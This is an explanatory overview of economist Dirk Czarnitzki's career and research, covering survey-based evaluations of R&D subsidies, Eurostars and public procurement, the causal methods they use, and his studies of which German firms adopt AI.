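# Dirk Czarnitzki: career and research in the economics of innovation and AI

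## Education, posts and the survey data he works with

Dirk Czarnitzki is an economist who studies innovation in firms. He trained in Germany, has worked at KU Leuven in Belgium since 2005, and is a research associate at ZEW, the Leibniz Centre for European Economic Research in Mannheim. The economics of innovation covers how firms develop new products and production methods, and how patents, finance, competition and public policy affect this. His work is mostly empirical and relies largely on surveys of firms. One of his main subjects is whether public money for research and development (R&D) leads firms to do more R&D. Since 2021 he and his co-authors have also used survey data to study which firms adopt artificial intelligence (AI) and whether those firms are more productive.

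### Posts and advisory work

Czarnitzki did his early research at ZEW and earned his doctorate in economics at the University of Duisburg-Essen. RePEc's *Dirk Czarnitzki*, his profile in a database of economics publications, dates the degree to 2004. He was then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. According to ZEW's *Prof. Dr. Dirk Czarnitzki*, his supervisors there were Bronwyn Hall and Guido Imbens. Hall is an economist who studies R&D and patents. Imbens is an econometrician who shared the 2021 Nobel memorial prize in economics for work on drawing causal conclusions from non-experimental data.

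Both connections appear in his later publications. He wrote a 2014 working paper with Hall and Hanna Hottenrott on patents as quality signals and their implications for financing R&D. He also wrote a 2016 paper with Paul Hünermund on R&D subsidies, whose title contains the term "local average treatment effect", a concept Imbens developed with Joshua Angrist.

In 2005 Czarnitzki moved to KU Leuven, where he is a professor in the Department of Management, Strategy and Innovation. According to KU Leuven's *Management, Strategy and Innovation (MSI)*, the department has about 25 faculty members, 30 doctoral students and 10 postdocs across campuses in Leuven, Brussels and Antwerp. It also houses ECOOM, a centre that monitors R&D and coordinates the Flemish contribution to the Community Innovation Survey (CIS), the European Union's survey of innovation in firms. Czarnitzki has therefore spent his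 career close to two of the teams that collect such data.

researchportal.be's *Dirk Czarnitzki*, an entry in a Flemish register of researchers, has him as a member of the department from May 2007, two years after ZEW's date for his arrival at the university. It also lists him as "Responsible" for the department from 1 January 2024, which suggests that he became its head then. Whether he still heads it is unclear. In August 2026 the department's own page gave him as the contact for a doctoral seminar and named nobody as head.

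He has remained affiliated with ZEW for two decades since the move, though RePEc puts it at only 2 per cent of his affiliation, with KU Leuven making up the rest. EconPapers' *Details about Dirk Czarnitzki*, last updated in January 2026, still lists both institutions. EconBiz's library record, *Dirk Czarnitzki*, also lists an undated affiliation with the Centre for Industrial Economics at the University of Copenhagen.

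He has published more than 80 articles in peer-reviewed journals, including *Research Policy*, *Management Science* and the *Review of Economics and Statistics*. Neither his ZEW biography nor ZEW's *Editorial Activities*, a list of its researchers' posts at journals, mentions an editorial role for him.

Czarnitzki has also carried out statistical evaluations for the European Commission, the World Bank, and the German and Flemish governments, according to ZEW. For the Commission, he sat on independent expert groups on R&D tax incentives and contributed to the evaluation of Eurostars, a programme that promotes innovation in small and medium-sized firms. He was an expert in the "Evaluation Helpdesk" of the Commission's department for regional policy and has advised its competition department. He also advises the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) and acts as an econometric expert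 in competition court cases.

Some of this work is public. The European Commission's economics department published his papers on the efficiency of public R&D spending in 2009 and on innovation policy and growth in 2013. He contributed to studies in 2023 and 2025 for the Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation, which advises the German government. In 2025 he and Hugo Confraria wrote a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether ideas are getting harder to find or Europe is instead poor at commercialising them. These clients are relevant to reading his policy research because some of the public bodies that commission evaluations from him also run support programmes for firms.

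### The Community Innovation Survey and the Mannheim panel

Each EU member state runs its own part of the Community Innovation Survey (CIS). Firms report whether they have recently introduced new products or processes, what they spent on innovation, who they cooperated with and whether they received public funding. ZEW conducts the German part, the Mannheim Innovation Panel (MIP). Most countries run the CIS every two years, but ZEW surveys German firms every year and tries to follow the same firms over time.

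The MIP covers firms with at least five employees. It uses a stratified random sample, which means that ZEW sorts firms into groups, for instance by industry and size, and then draws firms at random within each group. Small firms vastly outnumber large ones, so a simple random draw would contain hardly any of the large firms that do much of a country's R&D. Stratification lets ZEW draw a bigger share of the large firms. Researchers can then weight the answers so that the totals represent the whole economy.

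Between 25 and 35 per cent of the firms that ZEW approaches reply, which is a workable rate for a long business questionnaire. But if innovative firms are more willing to answer questions about innovation, the raw figures will overstate how innovative German business is. A low rate also leaves gaps in the panel, because a firm that answers in one year may skip the next. Far fewer firms therefore have an unbroken record than reply in any single year.

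The panel lets researchers compare a firm with itself over time. Suppose one firm is always well managed and another always badly managed. Researchers who look at a single year might mistake the effect of good management for the effect of a subsidy. They avoid this problem if they look only at how each firm changed between two years, because a constant difference drops out of the comparison. Differences that change over time remain a problem, for example when a new director arrives and applies for a subsidy in the same year.

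Surveys also cover activities that official registers do not record. Patents are a common measure of innovation, but Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer (2023) point out in *Artificial intelligence and firm-level productivity* that firms do not patent every AI method and that many use AI invented by others. The German survey for the reference year 2018 was therefore particularly useful to them because, unlike the standard CIS, it included questions about the use of AI. However, survey answers depend on what respondents know and how they understand the questions.

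Czarnitzki began working with the MIP early. In 2000, four years before his doctorate, he and Kornelius Kraft published "Haftungsregeln und Innovation" ("Liability rules and innovation"). It is the fourteenth entry in ZEW's *Articles in Refereed Journals Using MIP Data* (2025), a roughly chronological list that starts in 1995. He had five more articles on the list by the end of 2003. Of the 141 articles listed up to 2013, he wrote or co-wrote 26, twelve of them with Kraft.

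Judging by their titles, several of the papers based on this one questionnaire are about subsidies. Others cover eastern Germany's productivity gap, how firms finance R&D, how uncertain markets affect R&D investment, the link between innovation and credit ratings, and which firms buy licences. Firms choose what they do, which creates the same difficulty in nearly all of these topics.

### The selection problem

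Firms that receive a subsidy differ from other firms even before they receive it. Those with promising projects are more likely to apply, and a competent funding agency will pick the better applications. Similarly, a firm with good data and skilled programmers is more likely to adopt AI and would probably do well without it. Simply comparing firms that have a subsidy or use AI with firms that don't therefore mixes the effect of the subsidy or AI with existing differences, a problem economists call selection.

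An invented example of 200 firms shows how large the error can be. Some of the firms are research-intensive and the others do little research, and half of the 200 receive a grant. The grant leads a firm of either type to spend an extra €50,000 of its own money on R&D.

| | Research-intensive firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Own R&D spending without a grant | €500,000 | €100,000 |
| Own R&D spending with a grant | €550,000 | €150,000 |
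| Number of firms with a grant | 80 | 20 |
| Number of firms without a grant | 20 | 80 |

The firms with a grant spend €470,000 on average, and the firms without one spend €180,000. The gap is €290,000, nearly six times the true effect. To see where the rest comes from, consider what the grant recipients would have spent without the grant. With 80 research-intensive firms among them, their average would have been €420,000, which is already €240,000 more than the other group spends. In general:

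observed gap = effect on the recipients + gap that would have existed anyway

or, here, €290,000 = €50,000 + €240,000. The trouble is that nobody can observe the last term. A firm either gets the grant or does not, and what the recipients would have done without it has to be inferred from other firms.

Matching is one way to do so. The researcher pairs each firm that got a grant with a firm that did not but has similar observed characteristics, and compares spending within the pairs. In the example, a research-intensive recipient spends €550,000 and its partner €500,000, while any other recipient spends €150,000 and its partner €100,000. The difference in every pair is €50,000, which is the correct effect. Because there are 80 research-intensive recipients and only 20 possible partners for them, the researcher has to use each partner in several pairs. This makes the estimate less precise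 but does not bias it.

Firms differ in many ways, such as size, age, industry, location and past patents, so exact matches are rare. Researchers often use these characteristics to estimate how likely each firm was to receive a grant, then pair recipients with non-recipients that had similar probabilities. Some recipients may still have no counterpart. If every research-intensive firm had a grant, for example, researchers could not work out from the data what such firms do without one.

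The greater weakness of matching is that it can only use what the researcher observes. Suppose the two types of firm differ in their managers' ambition, and the survey has no question about it. The researcher would then unknowingly pair ambitious firms with unambitious ones, and the estimate in this example would stay at about €290,000. A long questionnaire such as the MIP helps by giving the researcher more characteristics to match on, but it cannot show that nothing important is missing.

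Researchers can get around unobserved differences between firms with an instrumental variable (IV), a factor that influences who gets a grant but affects R&D spending in no other way. Suppose two regions have the same mix of firms, half of each type, but by accident of budgeting the first can fund 60 per cent of its firms and the second only 20 per cent. Without any grants, firms in both regions would spend €300,000 on average. With them, the averages are €330,000 and €310,000. The larger budget has raised the share of funded firms by 40 percentage points and average spending by €20,000. Dividing €20,000 by 0.4 gives €50,000, the true effect of a grant. The researcher doesn't need to know which managers are ambitious, as long as both regions have the same share of them.

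It is easy to check in the data whether the budget shifts funding, but harder to check that it affects R&D in no other way, so the researcher has to argue for this. If the argument is wrong, the estimate can be far off. For example, if the first region also has better universities, and these add €10,000 to the average firm's R&D, the gap between the regions grows to €30,000 and the estimate becomes €75,000. Dividing by 0.4 turns an error of €10,000 into one of €25,000, and the weaker the instrument's influence on funding, the more the division magnifies such errors.

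The estimate also covers only firms whose funding depends on the size of the budget, and gives the average effect for them. This is the "local average treatment effect" of the paper with Hünermund. Comparing the regions gives no information about the effect on firms that would win a grant under either budget or under neither. When all firms respond alike, as in the example, this restriction makes no difference. Otherwise, an IV estimate and a matching estimate can differ and both be correct, because they average over different firms.

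## Studies of whether public support raises innovation

A firm that develops something new rarely captures all the benefit, because competitors and customers gain from it too. Some projects are therefore worthwhile for society but unprofitable for the firm, and a subsidy can lead the firm to undertake them. But officials can seldom tell such projects from ones the firm would carry out anyway, as Czarnitzki (2001) explained in *Die Auswirkungen der Forschungs- und Technologiepolitik auf die Innovationsaktivitäten ostdeutscher Unternehmen* ("The effects of research and technology policy on the innovation activities of East German firms"). When a firm uses a grant to pay for work it had already planned, public money replaces private money, which economists call crowding out.

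In much of his policy research, Czarnitzki tries to measure additionality, which is the R&D or innovation that happens only because of public support. He looks for either extra R&D spending (input additionality) or extra results, such as patents and sales of new products (output additionality).

### Matching: subsidies in Eastern Germany

After reunification, the German government supported firms in the East on a large scale. In 1996, about 60 per cent of innovating manufacturers there received public innovation funding, almost six times the share in the West. In *The Effects of Public R&D Subsidies on Firms' Innovation Activities*, Almus and Czarnitzki (2003) asked whether this money stimulated R&D or replaced what firms would have spent themselves. They considered all public R&D schemes together, matched recipients with similar unsupported firms, and found that support raised innovation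 activity by about four percentage points. In an earlier version, Almus and Czarnitzki (2001) reported that the effect was smaller for larger firms.

Czarnitzki's 2001 article made such a comparison using 640 observations of innovating East German manufacturers from the MIP, for 1996 and 1998. The firm had public support in 448 of these observations, which left only 192 as possible matches. He paired each supported firm with the most similar unsupported firm in the same broad industry group, based on size, age, market share and estimated probability of receiving support.

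The first attempt failed only on market share. Recipients still had about twice the share of their partners, because some had no close counterpart and were paired with a distant one. Czarnitzki therefore limited how different the two firms in a pair could be. Nineteen recipients, mostly with large market shares, then had no partner and were dropped. The other 429 shared 136 partners, so each partner was used about three times on average.

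The remaining recipients spent 9.91 per cent of their turnover on innovation and their matched partners spent 4.85 per cent, a difference of 5.06 percentage points. Czarnitzki repeated the procedure on 200 resampled datasets to account for the uncertainty added by matching. The standard error rose from 0.67 to 0.93, but the effect was still far from zero.

The study's main weakness is that its survey recorded whether a firm had support but not how much. By these estimates, a supported firm with a turnover of €10 million spends €991,000 on innovation, which is €506,000 more than it would have spent without support. If its grant was €300,000, the firm raised its own spending by €206,000, but if the grant was €600,000, it cut its own spending by €94,000. The result rules out that firms on average replaced their own money with public money one for one, but partial crowding out remains possible.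 Czarnitzki's conclusion that public funds complement private investment therefore goes further than his estimates support. He acknowledged that the price of the extra innovation was unknown and left the question to research with data on grant amounts.

The survey also does not measure the quality of a firm's ideas, which the funding agency sees, and this omission may matter a good deal. In *Evaluating the Impacts of Subsidies on Innovation Activities in Germany*, Hujer and Radic allowed for unobserved differences between firms, and positive effects remained only in eastern Germany.

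Czarnitzki's later work with the same kind of data had mixed results. *Additionality of Public R&D Grants in a Transition Economy* (Czarnitzki and Licht, 2006) found that grants raised both spending and patent applications. The effect on spending was larger in eastern than in western Germany, but western firms got more innovation out of their R&D. In a 2004 paper on Finland and Germany, Czarnitzki, Ebersberger and Fier found no significant effect of German subsidies on patenting by firms that did research on their own.

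In *Evaluation of public R&D policies*, Czarnitzki and Lopes Bento examined whether subsidies went to the right firms. They used matching in several countries to estimate how subsidies affected recipients and how they would have affected other firms. If the second effect were significantly larger, agencies would be funding the wrong firms. They found no systematic sign of this, but in all but one country, firms without subsidies would also have invested significantly more had they received them.

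### A budget rule as an instrument: Eurostars

Eurostars, a European programme that Czarnitzki helped to evaluate, offered a way to deal with the problem of unobserved project quality. *Estimating the Local Average Treatment Effect of R&D Subsidies*, a 2015 presentation by Czarnitzki and Hünermund, described how the programme allocates money. Firms from several countries apply together, with a small or medium-sized firm as the main applicant. A central evaluation scores each project from 0 to 600, but each country pays only for its own firms, so a project gets funding only if all its members' home countries still have money left.

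Their example has four countries, A to D, each with enough money for two firms.

| Rank of project | Home countries of its firms | Funding under national budgets | Funding under one common budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, B | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | B, B, C | No | Yes |
| 3 | A, C | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | No | No |
| 5 | C, D, D | Yes | No |
| 6 | A, C, D | No | No |

Both systems fund eight firms. Under national budgets, the first-ranked project uses up country B's budget, so the second-ranked project gets nothing while the fifth-ranked one is funded. The second project's lack of funding is unrelated to its merits. Czarnitzki and Hünermund used the availability of national money as their instrumental variable, comparing funded and unfunded firms whose projects had similar scores.

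This made the findings much more credible than those of the Eastern German studies. The data covered rejected applicants as well as successful ones, so every firm in the comparison had wanted a grant. The scores also recorded the evaluators' opinion of each project. Because money ran out at different points in the ranking, the comparison could extend beyond projects just above and below a single cut-off.

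The 2015 version used 1,192 observations of applicants from 2008 to 2011, with employment data for 761 of them. Funded firms added between 0.3 and 0.8 more employees a year than unfunded ones, depending on the controls, but none of these estimates was statistically significant. The abstract of an early version under the same title, however, described a large positive effect on job creation. In the working paper, Hünermund and Czarnitzki (2016) reported no average effect on firm growth. In the published article, *Estimating the causal effect of R&D subsidies in a pan-European program*, Czarnitzki and Hünermund (2019) again found no average effect on jobs or sales growth, but they did find positive effects for high-quality projects.

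If grants help only the better projects, a rule that passes over good projects for budget reasons reduces what the grants achieve. In the 2015 slides, each additional job required about €54,700 in grants under national budgets and €41,800 under a common one, a saving of 23 per cent. The saving was 27 per cent in the working paper. In the published article, a common budget would have led to 53 per cent more jobs and 48 per cent higher sales. If spending were the same, the increase in jobs would make the cost per job about 35 per cent lower. The common budget performs better in every version, but the size of the saving depends on the details of the estimation.

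One weakness of the instrument is that a country in recession might put little money into Eurostars while its firms grow slowly for other reasons, which would make grants look more effective than they are. The study controls for groups of countries and for economic growth, and notes that two firms from the same country can have different chances of funding because their foreign partners differ. The choice of outcomes is also a limitation, because R&D affects jobs and sales only indirectly and some of the firms had only two years to show results. The grants may have raised R&D spending without yet producing growth.

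### A change in the law: public procurement

Governments also influence innovation as customers. In 2009 Germany changed its procurement law so that public bodies could include innovative features in their requirements. For example, an agency that might once have ordered 280 street lights with 70-watt sodium lamps can now ask for a certain level of light in 18 streets, using 85 per cent less energy than the present system, and let bidders choose the method.

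In *Public procurement as policy instrument for innovation* (2018), Czarnitzki, Hünermund and Moshgbar studied whether public procurement contracts raised firms' sales of new products. They used data on 3,410 German firms from the 2013 wave of the Mannheim Innovation Panel (MIP). About a fifth of these firms had won a public contract between 2010 and 2012, but only 103 had one that included innovation work.

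Those 103 firms made 26.5 per cent of their 2012 turnover from new products, against 8.4 per cent for firms with ordinary public contracts and 8.1 per cent for firms with none. Much of the gap existed for other reasons. Comparing firms within industries gave a difference of 18.1 percentage points, and controlling for innovation spending, skills, exports and other characteristics cut this to 8.7. The authors then tried three more methods:

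| Method | Estimated effect of an innovation contract on sales of new products |
|---|---|
| Regression with controls | +8.7 percentage points of turnover |
| Matching, among 675 firms with public contracts | +7.7 percentage points of turnover |
| Instrumental variables | +10.3 percentage points of turnover |
| Same firms before and after 2009 | +52.5 per cent in new-product turnover |

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the first two methods adjust for almost the same observed characteristics, so they miss the same unobserved factors. The instruments in the third method were constructed from statistical patterns in the survey data, not from an outside event such as an exhausted Eurostars budget. The paper notes that this technique needs strong assumptions when the treatment is a simple yes or no.

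The fourth method adds the most. It follows 1,310 firms from 2006 to 2015, leaving out 2009, and so removes any constant difference between them. Average turnover from new products rose from €5.05 million to €6.12 million in firms that won innovation contracts, and fell from €4.43 million to €3.95 million in the others. The two groups' trends did not differ significantly before 2009. But the new law applied to all German firms at once, so the comparison is still between firms that won innovation contracts and firms that did not. A firm that developed a good product in 2010 might have won a contract because of it.

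Czarnitzki, Hünermund and Moshgbar also separated products that were new to the market from those that were new only to the firm. The contracts raised sales of products new only to the firm by 7.0 percentage points, while the 1.7-point effect on products new to the market was not statistically significant. They concluded that procurement mainly encourages incremental innovation, and repeated this in the published version, *Public Procurement of Innovation* (2020).

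The evidence for that contrast is weaker than the conclusion implies. Products new to the market made up only 2.0 per cent of the average firm's turnover, so an increase of 1.7 percentage points would be a rise of about 84 per cent, compared with 104 per cent for products new to the firm. With so few treated firms, the data cannot rule out a substantial effect on products new to the market. *Public Procurement, the Nature of Innovation, and Growth* (Arrieta Vidal and Zavala, 2026) offers some support for the conclusion. It reports that German firms more exposed to procurement introduced slightly fewer products new to the market, but its measure covers procurement in general, and the association may not be causal.

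Czarnitzki and his co-authors estimated that innovation contracts added €13 billion to German firms' turnover from new products in 2012. They multiplied the 8.7 points by the average turnover of the contract winners in their sample, €30.8 million, and by the estimated 4,868 such firms in Germany. The result is probably too high, because the survey oversamples large firms and the average does not appear to correct for that. It also includes whatever the government paid for the new products. Because nobody knows that amount, the researchers could not say whether the contracts created any demand among private customers. Like the Eastern German study, this one estimates the benefit but not the public cost.

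### Financing constraints and combined support

One argument for subsidies is that firms with good projects may be unable to raise the money for them. This is hard to observe, since a firm that does little R&D may be short of either money or ideas. Czarnitzki and Marek Giebel studied the question with a survey experiment, in an article that RePEc lists under December 2025. In a survey experiment, researchers control the circumstances that respondents react to. They might ask managers what they would do with an unexpected sum of money. A firm that would put it into R&D probably had projects it could not finance. Since the researchers set the scenario, neither the firm nor an agency selects who faces it. A general drawback of the method is that managers don't have to act on their answers, so their real decisions may differ.

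Another difficulty is that firms often receive several kinds of support at once. Researchers who study grants but ignore tax credits may attribute the effect of the credits to the grants. In 2024 Pierluigi Angelino, Czarnitzki and Birgitte Hovdan published a working paper on this "policy mix" in Belgium, where firms can get both R&D grants and tax credits. An agency chooses which projects receive a grant, whereas tax credits are generally open to any firm with eligible R&D.

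Grants and tax credits may each work alone but not work well together. Suppose a grant by itself adds €50,000 to a firm's R&D and a tax credit by itself adds €30,000. The two reinforce each other if together they add more than €80,000, but if they add less, part of the second measure is wasted on firms that already have the first. Testing this requires comparable firms in four groups (neither, grant only, credit only, both), which makes the selection problem harder. The Eastern German studies avoided this difficulty by treating all support as one, so they could not show which schemes worked.

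### Where the designs agree

The findings are more consistent for innovation spending than for its results. In the Eastern German studies, supported firms spent more on innovation than similar unsupported firms, by a statistically significant margin. Patents rose in one study but not in another, sales of new products rose with innovation contracts, and Eurostars grants had no average effect on growth.

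The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes, and a firm can spend more on R&D without inventing more, or invent more without growing. But the study with the most credible comparison is the one that found no average effect, which is a reason to be cautious about the larger estimates from matching. That result covers only small and medium-sized firms in one programme, and the average hides gains among the best projects, so it doesn't show that subsidies in general are ineffective.

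### Policy positions

Czarnitzki's policy recommendations are mostly about how to design support. With Licht, he suggested that moving some R&D subsidies between regions might increase Germany's total innovation. Grants had raised spending more in the East, but R&D was more productive in the West. With Hünermund, he favoured giving a common European budget a larger role in Eurostars. They recognised that national budgets exist because governments contribute more readily when the money goes to their own firms. In their 2015 calculation, splitting the money equally between common and national budgets lowered the cost per job to about €42,700, almost as low as under a fully common budget.

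Czarnitzki, Hünermund and Moshgbar supported the German procurement reform and expected similar benefits from the European Union's 2014 directives, which take the same approach. They wanted governments to use procurement alongside grants, because officials who write a tender cannot know every technology that might solve their problem, while firms applying for grants propose their own ideas. In their data, firms with R&D grants had higher sales both of products new to the market and of products new only to the firm, although this is a correlation.

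In the ZEW press release *Public Procurement Can Speed up Innovation*, Czarnitzki also argued that officials avoid risk because they answer personally for failures, while society as a whole shares the gains. As one remedy, he and his co-authors proposed that public bodies pay several firms to develop competing solutions and buy the finished product only once one of them had proved workable.

Two reports from 2025 cover broader questions. The one with Hugo Confraria for the Joint Research Centre is about the productivity of R&D, and its title names two possible problems: ideas may be getting harder to find, or Europe may have a "commercialization gap". If ideas are getting harder to find, each euro of research yields fewer inventions, and keeping up the pace of innovation takes more research or better-chosen projects. If the problem is commercialization, the inventions exist but European firms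 earn too little from them, and more research grants alone would not help much. Obstacles between invention and sale, such as a lack of finance or willing customers, would then matter more, and public procurement directly addresses the lack of customers.

In the other report, Czarnitzki, Marlies Schütz, Michael Ploder, Wolfgang Polt and Rainer Kattel consider whether it is time for an industrial policy in Germany, and discuss the justifications for such a policy, its risks and the conditions it would need. Industrial policy usually means that a government favours particular industries or technologies, so it depends heavily on officials choosing well. In Czarnitzki's earlier Eurostars study, the evaluators' scores helped to identify the projects that gained from a grant, but his procurement study stressed how little officials can know about technologies that do not exist yet.

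## Surveys of which firms adopt AI and what they innovate

Czarnitzki's research on AI relies on questions that ZEW added to the Mannheim Innovation Panel in 2019. He and his co-authors could therefore study AI with the same kind of data as in his work on subsidies, but they faced the same selection problem.

### The AI questions

The main question was a grid where firms could tick which of four AI methods they used in each of five areas. The methods were language or text understanding, image or pattern recognition, machine learning, and knowledge or expert systems, which draw on stored expertise to support decisions. The areas were products and services, automation of processes, interaction with clients, data analysis, and other areas. For instance, a manufacturer that used cameras and software to spot faulty parts could tick image recognition under automation. Two further questions covered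 who had developed the AI (mainly the firm, mainly others, or both) and the year the firm first used it.

Rammer, Fernández and Czarnitzki (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Industrial Innovation*, explain that the questionnaire's wording was deliberately simple because managers and owners fill it in, and few of them are AI specialists. Only active use of AI counted, so selling through an online platform that runs on AI or using standard software with AI built in did not qualify. The researchers later telephoned the firms that had reported using AI. Of the 65 per cent that took part, none named a passive use as its most important application.

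Patent data would have missed most of these firms, because only 30 per cent of AI users relied on patents to protect any of their technology, and 60 per cent used AI developed mainly by others. Robot data can also misidentify AI users, since a bank that screens loan applications with machine learning may own no robots, and a factory may have many robots that contain no AI.

### Adoption and world-first products in 2019

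Rammer and colleagues had 8,821 usable responses, 573 of them from AI users. They estimated that 5.8 per cent of German firms in the industries covered, or about 17,500 firms, used AI in the first half of 2019. ChatGPT was released more than three years later, so the figure is a poor guide to the use of generative AI. Adoption ranged from 1.0 per cent in wholesale trade to 18.3 per cent in software and IT services. It was 3.3 per cent among firms with five to nine employees and 30.8 per cent among those with at least 1,000.

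The 2023 productivity paper by Czarnitzki and colleagues used the same survey but reported that about 7 per cent of firms used AI (409 of 5,851). That is the share in its sample, which is higher than the estimated 5.8 per cent for all firms in the population because the survey oversamples large firms. Suppose a country has 900 small firms, of which 3 per cent use AI, and 100 large ones, of which 30 per cent do. The true rate is 5.7 per cent, but a sample of 100 small and 100 large firms would contain 33 users, or 16.5 per cent. Researchers could correct for this by counting each small firm nine times.

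The distortion was much smaller in the German survey, where the unweighted share was 6.5 per cent (573 of 8,821 firms). The productivity paper also dropped firms with incomplete or extreme answers, which explains the rest of the difference.

Rammer and colleagues compared the share of sales that AI users and other firms earned from products that were new to the world. The average was 2.9 per cent for AI users and 1.3 per cent for non-users. After controls for R&D, size, age, graduates, industry and other digital technology, AI use was still associated with an extra 1.3 percentage points. AI-using firms had total sales of about €1,235 billion, so the extra 1.3 points correspond to €16.1 billion, or 18.1 per cent of all German sales of such products. That share is large for so few firms because AI users included many of the biggest companies.

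The total is very uncertain. The standard error of 0.6 points implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 2.5 points, or about €1.5 billion to €31 billion. The researchers had no instrumental variable for AI use and did not claim that AI caused these sales.

The link also depended on who built the AI. Firms that developed it mainly in-house were 3.5 percentage points more likely than non-users to have introduced a world-first product. For firms with mainly external AI, the difference was 0.8 points and not statistically significant, although they were 11.9 points more likely than non-users to have introduced some kind of new product. Rammer and colleagues suggest that suppliers sell the same AI to other customers, so it rarely gives a firm something unique.

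### Unfilled vacancies

A shortage of skilled staff could lead a firm to use AI for some of the work, or it could hold adoption back, because AI also needs skilled people to install and run it. Carioli, Czarnitzki and Fernández (2024), in *Evidence on the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 2,961 German firms. They counted the vacancies in 2017 that each firm had failed to fill, filled late, or filled with someone who lacked the required skills. They looked at which of the firms had adopted AI by the 2019 survey.

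Of the firms with such vacancies, 4.4 per cent had adopted AI, compared with 2.2 per cent of the others. According to the regressions, a firm of average size with no unfilled vacancies had a 2.4 per cent probability of adopting AI. Five unfilled vacancies added 2.2 percentage points, while five successful hires added 0.2. The link between unfilled vacancies and adoption was strongest for jobs that required a degree, especially in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). Only 89 firms had adopted AI, so these finer comparisons depend on very few cases.

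Ambitious firms may both advertise more jobs and try more new technology. To address this, the 2024 version used price competition as an instrumental variable, on the assumption that firms under price pressure cannot offer high wages and so struggle to recruit. With this instrument, a 10 per cent increase in unfilled vacancies raised the probability of adoption by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points in the ordinary regression. The instrument is doubtful because price pressure could also lead firms to adopt AI to cut costs.

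In a revised version of the paper, Carioli, Czarnitzki and Fernández (2026) replaced the earlier instrument with two measures of the local labour market, the number of people who worked for bankrupt firms in the district and the average number of vacancies at firms in the same district and narrow industry. The estimate stayed positive but fell from 0.8 to 0.2 points, so its size depended heavily on the instrument. The new instruments are more plausible, though a local boom in an industry could still raise both vacancies and AI use.

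The revised paper also followed 2,123 firms that had not adopted AI by 2019. Those that had reported any shortage in 2017 were 4.3 percentage points more likely to use AI in the 2021, 2023 or 2025 surveys. AI is unlikely to have caused shortages reported years earlier, but an ordinary regression like this one cannot rule out that ambitious firms are more likely both to report shortages and to adopt AI.

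### Circular-economy innovation

*Adoption of Circular Economy Innovations* (Czarnitzki, Lepers and Pellens, 2025) examined whether firms that used AI were more likely to introduce innovations that support a circular economy, in which products and materials stay in use for longer and less is wasted. The sample from the 2021 survey had 6,649 firms, of which 719 used AI. About 77 per cent of the AI users had introduced such an innovation, compared with 58 per cent of the others. Controls for size, R&D, public support and attitudes to climate change reduced the gap to 10.2 percentage points.

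The study counted an innovation if it brought even a small improvement in any of 13 areas, including energy use, recycling and noise, and the improvement could be a side effect. This very broad definition makes the study better evidence about innovations with some environmental benefit than about the redesign of products for reuse.

Matching gave a similar gap of 11.2 points. A more informative check compared each of 2,942 firms with itself across the 2021 and 2023 surveys. AI use was still associated with a 9.0-point higher probability of a circular-economy innovation. Of the three types of innovation, the link remained statistically significant for those that reduced pollution and similar harm from production, but not for those that saved energy and materials or brought benefits when customers used the product. Even the remaining link could have another cause, such as a firm modernising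 its factory and installing AI and cleaner machinery together.

The study's instrumental-variable estimate is much less credible. An effect of 73.6 percentage points would raise the average non-user's probability from 58 per cent to over 130 per cent. One of the two instruments was internal resistance to innovation, which could easily block an environmental innovation whether or not the firm used AI. Firms that reported resistance were also more likely to use AI, perhaps because firms that attempt more innovation meet more opposition. If so, the instrument partly measures how innovative a firm is, which is the difference it was supposed to remove.

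### The 2025 review: who adopts and who builds

*Adoption of AI by Firms* (Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer, 2025), a working paper, gives the widest view of adoption. It reviews other research and adds new results from the German survey. By 2023, 12 per cent of German firms used AI, which the paper compares with 7 per cent before 2018. The earlier figure appears to be the unweighted one from the productivity paper. The weighted estimates from Rammer and colleagues, 5.8 per cent for 2019 and 10.1 per cent for 2021, are a better basis for the trend.

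In 2019, 30 per cent of firms using AI had methods for understanding language. By 2023, 62 per cent had methods for understanding language or generating text, making this the most common type of AI. Adoption still differed widely between industries, at 32 per cent in computer programming and 2 per cent in food manufacturing.

The share of firms using AI that relied on systems developed mainly by others rose from 60 per cent in 2019 to 70 per cent in 2023, while the share that mainly built their own stayed at around 15 per cent. If the 2019 pattern still holds, adoption is growing mostly through AI developed by others, which had no clear link to world-first products.

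Czarnitzki and colleagues ran regressions on 32,238 observations from 2019 to 2025 to find out which firms adopt AI, using each firm's characteristics from the previous period. They also analysed the 2025 survey separately, distinguishing general AI from generative AI. The table converts some of their results into percentage-point differences in the probability of use, with the other characteristics held constant.

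| Difference between firms | AI, 2019–2025 | General AI, 2025 | Generative AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many employees | +2.1 | +4.0 | +5.0 |
| Twice as old | −0.6 | not significant | −2.3 |
| Continuous R&D, compared with no innovation | +15.2 | +34.3 | +34.5 |
| Occasional R&D, compared with no innovation | +11.0 | +31.9 | +30.8 |
| Share of graduates 10 points higher | +0.8 | +1.9 | +2.8 |

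Continuous R&D is associated with a 15.2-point difference, as large as the difference between two firms when one is more than 100 times the size of the other. Percentage-point differences tend to grow as a technology spreads beyond a small minority of firms, so the larger numbers for 2025 do not necessarily mean that these characteristics have become more important.

In the regressions, firm age had no significant link with in-house AI development, and firms that adopted AI before 2015 were, if anything, slightly older. The review's conclusion therefore overstates the role of age when it describes firms that build their own AI or adopted it early as tending to be younger than their peers. The clearest evidence linking AI to younger firms is for generative AI.

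Firms with a higher share of graduates were more likely to use generative AI, either alone or with general AI, but slightly less likely to use only general AI. The type of degree may explain this. Pulito, Pytliková and colleagues (2026), in *Who adopts AI?*, found that in Denmark, STEM degrees in the workforce predicted the use of core AI technologies, while other degrees were associated with generative AI. The German regressions do not separate graduates by type of degree.

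### How many firms used AI in 2025

The 2025 sample also shows how much the adoption rate depends on the question. Of its 4,972 firms, 229 used only general AI, 516 used only generative AI and 1,210 used both:

229 + 516 + 1,210 = 1,955 firms, or 39 per cent of the sample

A survey that covered only general AI would have found 1,439 users (229 + 1,210), or 29 per cent, and missed more than a quarter of the firms that used some form of AI. The two categories may also overlap. In earlier surveys the list of general methods already included text generation, so some of the 1,210 firms may have reported the same chatbot under both headings. This cannot be determined from the review, because the appendix meant to define its sample and variables contains only a note to add them.

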